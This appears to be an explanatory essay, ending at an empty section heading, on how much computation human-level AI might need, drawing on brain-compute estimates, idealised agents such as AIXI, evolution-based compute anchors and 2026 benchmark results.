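# How little computing human-level AI could need: efficiency gaps and the shape of AI progress

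## The claim and the quantities it turns on

No one knows how much computing a human-level AI would need, and published estimates differ by many factors of ten. Human-level AI means a system that can do the whole range of human cognitive work about as well as people do. The amount of computing needed affects when such a system might arrive and how many organisations could afford to build one.

People can already write down a recipe for intelligence that would work if computing were unlimited. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes the best understood one, an idealised agent called AIXI. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, updates the weights after each observation, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Under that weighting, no other agent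 does better on average. But no machine can run AIXI, because it is incomputable, and brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing to improve steadily. The human brain does everything people do with a finite amount of computing, so the question is how small a fraction of the idealised amount is enough.

### Three readings of the claim

"Intelligence needs little computing" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

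On the idealised-recipe reading, the claim is that human-level AI needs far less computing than a procedure such as weighing every possible program. Anyone who accepts that the brain's work is computation should accept this, but it is almost no use to an engineer, because nearly any finite computing budget is tiny compared with what such procedures need.

The bolder frontier reading is that developers could train a human-level system with far less computing than they now use for their most capable models. The example of the brain does not settle this, because a person starts learning with a body and nervous system that evolution has already shaped. It is unclear how much of that evolutionary history should count as part of the computing used in training.

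On the existing-hardware reading, a finished human-level system could run on machines that people already own. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming computer of January 2023 would be enough. His estimate covers running the system, not training it, and assumes that its builders already know how to make it and have spent a few years improving the algorithm. Jacob Cannell made a stronger claim, which includes training, in a reply to a reader of the essay *Brain Efficiency: Much More than You Wanted to Know*. He argued that developers who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model as a population of about 1,000 agents on about 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work). Each agent would draw about a kilowatt, roughly 100 times what a brain uses.

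The existing-hardware reading could be true even if the frontier reading is false. For example, a training run larger than any so far might produce a model that fits on one graphics card.

### Units and measures

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on ordinary (floating-point) numbers, and FLOP/s is the number done per second. A processor that sustains 10^15 FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) completes about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a job of 10^26 FLOP is six orders of magnitude, or a million times, larger than one of 10^20. As Joseph Carlsmith noted in a report for Open Philanthropy, computers also need memory and memory bandwidth (the speed at which data reaches the processor), which FLOP counts leave out, and a chip with plenty of FLOP/s can still have too little memory to hold a model.

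Training compute is the computation used to train a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. If a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train and 10^12 FLOP to produce each word, it must produce a trillion words before its inference compute equals its training compute. Developers can also trade one for the other. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers. This technique brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model's performance therefore depends on its inference compute as well as its training.

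Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. The standard example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, newer methods could match it with one forty-fourth of the training FLOP. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), point out that the same kind of progress can also be stated as more capability from a fixed amount of training computation. Algorithmic efficiency doesn't include changes in the price of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts growth in FLOP per dollar at about 1.3-fold a year and growth in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold. The claim is about the computation needed for a given capability, which falls about threefold a year on those figures. The dollar cost falls nearly fourfold because each FLOP also gets cheaper.

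Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. Genewein and colleagues estimate its annual growth by multiplying 1.5 for better hardware (slightly higher than the rate above), 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10.

Sample efficiency means how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A person who masters a card game in 50 rounds is a hundred times as sample-efficient as a program that needs 5,000. The program might still use less computation in total if it does very little work per round.

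### Why a gap needs a task and a level

An efficiency gap is the ratio of the resources one method uses for a result to the resources a better method, or the brain, uses for the same result. The ratio has a definite value only for a fixed task and level of performance. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers more efficiently than any brain.

Even when two programs do the same task, the ratio between the amounts of computing they need depends on the level of performance required. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared small language models of two designs: the LSTM, the leading design for text before 2017, and the transformer, which replaced it. The paper measured how much training compute each design needed to bring its prediction error on text down to a given threshold. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the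 transformer to reach a threshold of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach the stricter threshold of 2.5.

Suppose the older method's error, above the floor that no method can beat, falls with compute C as C^(−α), and the newer method's falls faster, as C^(−β). To reach the same error, the older method then needs a multiple of the newer method's compute that grows as C^(1 − α/β), where C is the older method's compute. If α is four fifths of β, this multiple grows tenfold for every 100,000-fold increase in C. Gundlach and colleagues therefore replace the single multiplier with a function of compute, and they show that progress can look exponential against one baseline method and be zero against another.

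The level matters just as much for the frontier reading. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the least compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has fallen rapidly. At the top of the range, though, the amount of compute accounts for between 73% and 88% of performance across the paper's estimates. Evidence that developers can match last year's best model with little compute therefore doesn't show that they can reach a new level with little compute.

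"Human-level" is similarly ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues use it to mean matching the median person on most cognitive tasks. Byrnes meant the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century. The term is even harder to apply to current systems because their abilities are what Bengio and colleagues call "jagged". A model may answer expert questions in science and then miscount the objects in a picture. Such a system may be far more efficient than the brain on one task and unable to do the next with any amount of computing.

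### The argument in full

The case for expecting cheap human-level AI soon runs as follows.

1. The brain does all human cognitive work on a finite and fairly modest amount of computation, so that amount is enough.
2. Present AI methods use far more computation, or far more data, than the brain does for the same results.
3. AI research is on the steep part of its progress curve, the middle stretch where each year or each unit of effort brings the largest gains.
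4. Therefore a large fall in the cost of human-level AI is near.

Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy has a useful analogy for the first premise. Someone who wonders whether there are enough bricks to build a bridge over the local river can count the bricks in the one such bridge that already exists. That many bricks is enough, but fewer might do. Similarly, the brain's computation is enough for human-level intelligence, but the true requirement may be well below it. The existing bridge also comes without plans, so the premise establishes that a solution exists but leaves open how hard it is to find.

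The second premise depends on comparing like with like. Comparing all the computation used to train a model with the computation a brain uses to run mixes two different quantities. So does comparing a model that has read much of the internet with one person who has not.

The timing depends entirely on the third premise, which is also the hardest to check. Genewein and colleagues describe a race between AI's growing help with research and the growing effort each further advance requires. The outcome depends on the difference between the two growth rates, which is hard to measure early on. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

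A little arithmetic shows how much work the third premise does. If the required computation falls by a constant factor g each year, a gap of size G closes in log G / log g years. The table takes a gap of a million and a gap of ten, and sets a threefold yearly fall beside a much slower one. (Real progress curves bend, so the constant rates are only for illustration.)

| | Steep: requirement falls 3-fold a year | Flat: requirement falls 1.1-fold a year |
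|---|---|---|
| **Large gap (1,000,000)** | 243-fold fall in five years; gap closes in about 13 years | 1.6-fold fall in five years; gap closes in about 145 years |
| **Small gap (10)** | 10-fold fall, complete in about 2 years | 1.6-fold fall in five years; gap closes in about 24 years |

Only the top left cell matches the argument's conclusion. In the flat column, the first five years are the same whether the gap is millionfold or tenfold. A large gap makes a large fall possible but does not determine when it will happen.

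Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* links the timing of human-level AI to how close the brain comes to the physical limits of efficiency. If brains are near those limits, economically competitive AI has to become brain-like and will use predictable, brain-like amounts of computing and data, so hardware trends help predict when it will arrive. If brains are highly inefficient, hardware trends are a weaker guide, although Cannell would then expect human-level AI well before any slowdown in Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. The argument helps predict when the hardware will be ready but not when the missing algorithms will be found, and Cannell thinks a lack of algorithmic knowledge is what holds the field back.

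### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI systems have now solved major open problems in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues' examples include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports solutions to two open problems in black hole physics, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the model wrote in 30 hours.

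Ordinary commissioned work has proved harder. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, which took professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An AI agent receives the same brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that meet this standard. In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at its high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also lists 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for the preceding Fable 5.1.

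That is a very fast rise, but it is not a clean measure of efficiency, because some of it came from spending more on inference and organising it better. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the index's July update, explains how Claude Fable 5 reached an intermediate score of 16.1%. The evaluators had added a second agent that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction until it passed or the budget ran out. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models. The scores alone therefore cannot show how far the computation per finished project has fallen.

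The index also leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with people, so even a perfect score would fall short of human-level AI as defined above. The research group Epoch AI also found gaps when it tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65% for the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two in its title, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

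No machine yet matches humans across all tasks, so nobody can measure the efficiency gap at human level directly. Estimates have to come from narrower tasks that both people and machines do, or from the brain.

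## How much computing the human brain does

Researchers estimate the brain's computing as the number of FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work, assuming that someone has already written the right software. The brain has no FLOP/s rating of its own, because its cells do not do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. The estimates differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's biology a computer would have to reproduce.

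### Scaling up from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and on his account each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a million detections, repeated ten times a second, take 100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

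Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the check is weak.

The scaling factor is also uncertain. Moravec scaled by size, but by his own numbers the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. Scaling by neurons would cut his estimate to 10^12. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith considers scaling by mass, volume, neurons, synapses and energy use, and finds factors between 10^3 and 10^6.

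A more serious problem with Moravec's estimate is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in lighting and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells use roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for one retina, far more than Moravec allowed. Scaling these figures up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because the networks may use much more computation than the task requires.

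Moravec's estimate is for efficient programs that reproduce the combined output of about a thousand neurons at a time, rather than simulating each neuron. His total works out to about 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating how much computing would match the brain's in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which builds up an estimate from the brain's cells.

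A neuron receives signals along branches called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to other neurons. The spike reaches each of them at a junction called a synapse, where it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight. The estimate of how much computing this signalling does has three steps.

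1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.
2. An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes a second, far more than the brain's energy supply could support.
3. Each crossing costs at least 1 FLOP, to add the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP for finer details, such as the way the effect of a spike builds and fades over time. The total is then 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

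The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. A fairly simple model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^15 for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron and about 10^17 for the whole brain. Carlsmith had the impression that many computational neuroscientists would consider the Hodgkin–Huxley equations more detailed than the brain's tasks require.

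The computing needed for learning is harder to estimate, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain uses something like the gradient descent that trains artificial networks, learning would roughly double the computing needed to run the network. Some of the physical changes involved are also slow, with adult mice losing and regrowing only 3% to 5% of the small spines on their dendrites over two weeks. Carlsmith concluded that learning plausibly fits within the same range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. David Dalrymple, one of the experts he interviewed, gives a much higher estimate for learning and memory, at about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second. With 10^14 synapses, learning and memory alone would take 10^17 FLOP/s.

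All these totals assume that a synapse needs no computing while no spike is crossing it. A program that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, before counting the FLOP that each update takes.

### Three other methods

Carlsmith's functional method resembles Moravec's but also uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the network would use about 10^10 FLOP/s. To extend this to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how many times more computation the network would need to match human vision. With guesses of 1% and 100 times, the estimate is 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. His most demanding assumptions raise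 it to as much as 3 × 10^17. He described both guesses as "very made-up", so the result is only weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low.

The limit method starts from the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information and gives a ceiling of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s for a computer running on the brain's power.

The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. The research group AI Impacts estimated this traffic for the brain and multiplied it by the ratio of FLOP/s to traffic in eight supercomputers, which gave 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a looser comparison with a V100, a 2017 graphics processor, and his reasoning suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith did not check either estimate.

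Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are personal judgements by an author trained in philosophy. He also warned that the experts he reached may have leaned towards low estimates. The methods are not fully independent either, since several use the same uncertain counts of neurons and synapses.

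### A lifetime of brain computation

A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so if the brain runs at the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, theirs has done the equivalent of about 10^24 FLOP. Nvidia rates the B200, a data-centre chip, at about 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic. At full speed, one B200 would take about 14 years to do 10^24 FLOP, and 5,000 of them would take about a day.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The table compares a training run of 10^26 FLOP with a lifetime of brain computation.

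| Assumed brain FLOP/s | FLOP in 10^9 seconds | Training run of 10^26 FLOP, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 10,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 100 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1 |

On the central estimate, training one of these models took at most about a hundred times the computation of a human lifetime. The uncertainty about the brain's computation is larger than that ratio. At the top of Carlsmith's range, training took no more computation than about one lifetime, and at the bottom it took up to about ten thousand times as much.

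A hundredfold ratio does not by itself establish an efficiency gap, because the model and the person can do different things. A frontier model can write in dozens of languages and answer specialist questions in more fields than any person could study, while a 32-year-old can drive, cook, look after a child and learn an unfamiliar job on site. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a third of the lifetime figure, but that does not make it three times as efficient as a person.

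The comparison also counts everything the brain does, including sight, movement and sleep. Jacob Cannell narrowed it to the parts of the cortex that handle language, which he estimated at about 10^13 FLOP/s, or 10^22 FLOP over 10^9 seconds. By that estimate, GPT-3's training used about 30 times as much computing as a person's language areas use in that time. This comparison matches the subject matter more fairly, but GPT-3 had still read far more than any person and reasoned much less well.

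These figures provide little evidence that current AI methods use a million times more computation than they need. A gap that large could still exist, but showing it would take evidence that the brain uses far more computation than its tasks require, or a fairer comparison of what brains and AI systems can do.

### Whether a neuron does more than add

The low end of the mechanistic estimate assumes that a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the sum is high enough, but real dendrites also process the signals they carry. As *Dendrites and Efficiency* recounts, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting the output of one pyramidal neuron, a common type in the cortex, takes an artificial network with at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body.

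Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, found a much larger requirement when they tried to predict individual spikes to the millisecond. They fed random input patterns to a detailed computer simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and trained artificial networks to predict its output. This took a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, whereas a network with a single hidden unit copied a textbook neuron that only sums its inputs well. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the Hebrew University brain centre where the team worked, puts the requirement at 600 to 900 simple artificial units per neuron.

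Most of the difficulty came from one kind of receptor, called NMDA. The current through an NMDA receptor depends on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the timing of earlier inputs matters. When the team removed the NMDA currents from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

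Carlsmith calculated that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. One such network for each of the brain's 10^11 neurons would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, two million times his central figure. He did not treat this as strong evidence, partly because the team expected that a smaller network might do the same job.

*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that expectation by matching the same simulated neuron with a model designed to resemble a neuron. The model keeps a small set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, and a small network updates them as inputs arrive. The earlier network needed about 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The new model reached the same standard of accuracy with about 53,000, or about 8,000 in a version that first sums the inputs from neighbouring synapses, as a dendritic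 branch does.

At two FLOP per parameter every millisecond, the 8,000-parameter version needs about 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s per neuron, or 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. This total is probably still too high, because about four fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are small cells with relatively few synapses. If only the remaining fifth needed a network of this size, the total would be about 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly three times the top of Carlsmith's range. So most of the apparent excess came from describing the neuron with an ill-suited network.

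The rat results, however, may understate how much computing a human neuron does. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares simulated human and rat neurons from the same layers of the cortex. Networks of every depth tested predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron, because the human neuron has a larger dendritic tree and a steeper NMDA response. The networks in all of these experiments also copy simulated neurons, and nobody has been able to record every input and output of a living neuron to check how accurate the simulations are.

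Copying a neuron's output also doesn't show that the brain uses all of the neuron's complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a real neuron a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano was very sceptical that a single neuron could do this. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) approaches the question in software. It builds networks out of Spieler's model neurons and varies the number of memories in each neuron while keeping the number of neurons fixed. Experiments of this kind can measure how much a network's performance on a task improves when its neurons are more complex.

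### Synapses and parameters

People often compare the brain with an AI model by treating each synapse as one parameter. On that basis, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 parameters, about 600 to 6,000 times as many as GPT-3's 175 billion.

Judging by the neuron experiments, a synapse in the cortex could be equivalent to several parameters rather than one. The simulated rat neuron had 1,278 input channels. A simple summing model of it uses about one parameter per channel but predicts spikes poorly, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smallest model from Spieler and colleagues that met their standard of 0.991 had 5,329 parameters, or about four per channel.

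Counting the information the brain stores points in the opposite direction. Moravec allowed one byte per synapse, or 100 terabytes for the brain. Steven Byrnes argues that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge found in a 2022 large language model, and scales up from such a model's compressed size. He thinks the brain needs so many synapses because it cannot reuse them. An image-recognition program can store one edge detector and apply it everywhere in a picture, whereas the visual cortex has to learn edge detection separately for each part of the visual field.

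The weak point in his estimate is the assumption that a 2022 language model already held what a person's language areas hold. If those areas store things the model lacked, the estimate is too low. Spare capacity might also help a brain learn from less experience, even if what it learns would fit in a smaller space. A synapse count therefore does not determine how large an equivalent AI model would have to be.

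### When memory is the limit

A B200 has enough FLOP/s for Carlsmith's central estimate, but only about 190 gigabytes of memory. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take more than 500 B200s. When Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step.

The speed of memory access also matters. A B200 can read about 8 × 10^12 bytes a second. If it used each one-byte weight for only one multiplication and one addition before fetching the next, it would manage about 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than 1% of its rated speed. AI companies avoid most of this loss by serving many users at once, which lets them use each fetched weight in many calculations. A brain-like system working alone would have fewer chances to reuse weights this way. The brain largely avoids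 the problem because its synapses both store the weights and do the calculations.

Memory could raise the requirement, but how much storage is needed is disputed. If an equivalent program needs a separate number for every synapse, memory will be a tighter limit than arithmetic. If Byrnes is right that 10 gigabytes is enough, one chip could hold many times what the program needs.

### What the brain does and what the task needs

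Every estimate so far is of the computation it takes to work the way the brain does, but a computer might do the same tasks with less. Byrnes thinks the difference is very large. He compares imitating the brain to multiplying numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which takes vastly more computation than using the laptop's multiplication instruction and gives the same answer.

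Byrnes also cites attempts to reproduce the Super Nintendo in software. The console, released in 1990, had a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted an exact copy struggled to run it at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, although less exact copies had played the same games in the 1990s on 25-megahertz machines. By analogy, he lowers the brain estimate by perhaps a factor of 100 for a program that uses the brain's methods without imitating its cells, though he does not derive that number.

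Evidence from a few small nervous systems supports him. In a circuit that helps locusts avoid collisions, a single neuron appears to use its chemistry and electricity to carry out a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication, which a computer could do directly. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that control its muscles, and fairly simple neuron models reproduce those rhythms. But Eve Marder, who studies the crab circuit, told Carlsmith that most models fail to capture its smooth transitions from one rhythm to another. More broadly, she said that nobody can tell which details are safe to leave out without knowing what a circuit is for, and that this is unknown for most of the brain.

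The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations, and a shortage of FLOP/s was not the main obstacle.

Biology also gives reasons to expect that AI could match the brain with less computing. Evolution had to build the brain from slow, unreliable parts, keep it small enough to fit in a skull, and modify old designs instead of starting again. Engineers have none of these constraints. A neuron's complexity also doesn't guarantee that it does much useful computing. Carlsmith points out that a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, even though predicting one may take a supercomputer.

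For these reasons he found the arguments that the requirement is below his range stronger than the arguments that it is above. But the savings may not extend to everything people do. Christiano expects that for at least some tasks, the brain uses most of its resources and works nearly as efficiently as possible. For those tasks, the minimum amount of computing would be close to what the brain does.

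## Upper and lower bounds on the computing that intelligence needs

The brain gives one estimate of how much computing is enough. Other possible amounts are far larger or far smaller. The table lists them in order, with a typical 2026 training run for comparison.

| Way of producing a human-level system | Computing needed |
|---|---|
| Weigh every possible program | Unlimited |
| Try every program of up to *l* bits | About 2^*l* times what one program uses |
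| Rerun the evolution of nervous systems | About 10^41 FLOP |
| *For comparison: train a typical Claude model of 2026* | *Under 10^26 FLOP* |
| Learn as a brain does for 32 years | About 10^24 FLOP |
| Learn from better data, with better algorithms than the brain's | Perhaps 10^14 to 10^20 FLOP |

The last row is the most speculative, and nobody has proved a minimum below it.

### Weighing every program

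AIXI, the idealised agent at the top of the table, relies on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the data seen so far. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula for the weight M of a string x of ones and zeros:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

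Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to the sum and a 20-bit program about a millionth, so short programs contribute the most. To find the probability that the next bit is a 1, the method appends a 1 to the string and divides the new string's weight by the old one's. After a long run of 010101, for example, "repeat 01 forever" is a much shorter program than one that lists every bit and then breaks the pattern, so the method assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing.

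*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes AIXI, an agent that gives each program q that might describe the environment a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A plan's expected reward is the sum of its rewards in each environment that fits the history so far, each multiplied by that environment's weight.

No computer can work out these sums exactly, because there is no general method for telling whether a program that has run for a year without printing x will ever print it. A computer could run all the programs side by side and add each one's weight when its output appears. The total would climb towards M(x), but nobody could tell how far it still had to go. Predictions are harder still, because each one divides one unfinished total by another, so the estimate can move up or down as the programs run. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) formally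 distinguishes M, which can be approached from below, from the predictions, which only settle in the limit.

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It searches only among programs of up to *l* bits that take at most *t* steps to choose each action.

1. Before it starts, it checks every string of a chosen length to see whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates the reward it expects. It keeps the programs that have such a proof.
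2. At each turn, it runs all the remaining programs for *t* steps.
3. It takes the action proposed by the program that claims the highest expected reward.

By its own measure, AIXItl does at least as well as any program that is at most *l* bits long, runs for at most *t* steps per turn, and makes claims about its own performance that can be proved. Each turn takes AIXItl about *t* × 2^*l* steps. If *l* is 1,000 bits (125 bytes), that is about 10^301 times the work of a single program. The initial search through proofs normally takes even more computing, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

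These figures show that blind search needs a lot of computing, but they do not show that intelligence does. Hutter's theory measures how few observations a learner needs and does not count how long it computes. His example is a message encrypted with RSA, a common code that is secure because large numbers are hard to factorise. The rule for decrypting the message is short, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it, but applying it could take impossibly long.

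Approximations of Solomonoff's method that need less computing may already be in use. Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict text can be seen as a resource-limited version of it. However, Hutter raises the possibility that human intelligence depends on knowledge stored in our genes that took evolution an enormous amount of computation to find, in which case a short, general algorithm might take far too long to rediscover it.

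### Rerunning evolution

If evolution did the part of the search that took the most computing, repeating its work should be enough to produce intelligence. Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing that would take in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on "biological anchors". The report forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to Epoch AI, Cotra compared the training compute required with six biological quantities, including the computation a brain does by the age of 32 and all the computation that nervous systems have ever done.

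Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation for evolution in full:

1. The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. About 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at any one time. Most were tiny, so Cotra used nematode worms as the average ancestor.
3. Each worm's nervous system does about 10^4 FLOP/s, which makes 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole population.
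4. Over 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^41 FLOP.

That is 10^15 times as much as a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Worms dominate the total because there are so many of them. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would do about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms. For most of human evolution, there were far fewer people.

Cotra's total depends heavily on the figure of 10^4 FLOP/s for each worm, which is only about 33 FLOP/s per neuron for a worm with 302 neurons, such as *C. elegans*. Carlsmith's central estimate for people is about 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. Using his rate for worms would raise Cotra's total to about 3 × 10^43 FLOP, although worm neurons have far fewer connections and probably need less computing.

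Sempere objects that the calculation leaves out the animals' environment. Neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a simulation has to supply something to sense, just as a program that learns Go needs a board. The extra computation could be trivial or overwhelming, depending on how detailed the environment is. The video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, so running one such world for 10^16 seconds would add only 5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the other extreme, Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, list an estimate of 10^60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule.

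Ahuja and Schmidt prefer to start from the energy the Earth has received from the Sun. If all of it had gone into computation at the physical limit of efficiency, the total would be about 10^45 FLOP. Life is much less efficient. At the human brain's rate of computation per joule, the total would be 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and at the whole body's rate it would be 2 × 10^40. These two totals are close to Cotra's figure, which is mildly reassuring, but both methods depend on the same uncertain estimate of how much the brain computes.

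Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, counted neurons instead of animals. They estimated that the world contains about 10^25 neurons, about a tenth of them in insects. They calculated that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Multiplying out their inputs gives a low end nearer 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s.

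Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need far less computing than evolution did to produce intelligence, because evolution did not select specifically for it. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it favoured intelligence only when the benefits outweighed drawbacks such as a brain that used more energy or a longer childhood. An engineer could select directly for reasoning and gradually make the tests harder. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computing needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

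### Whether evolution was lucky

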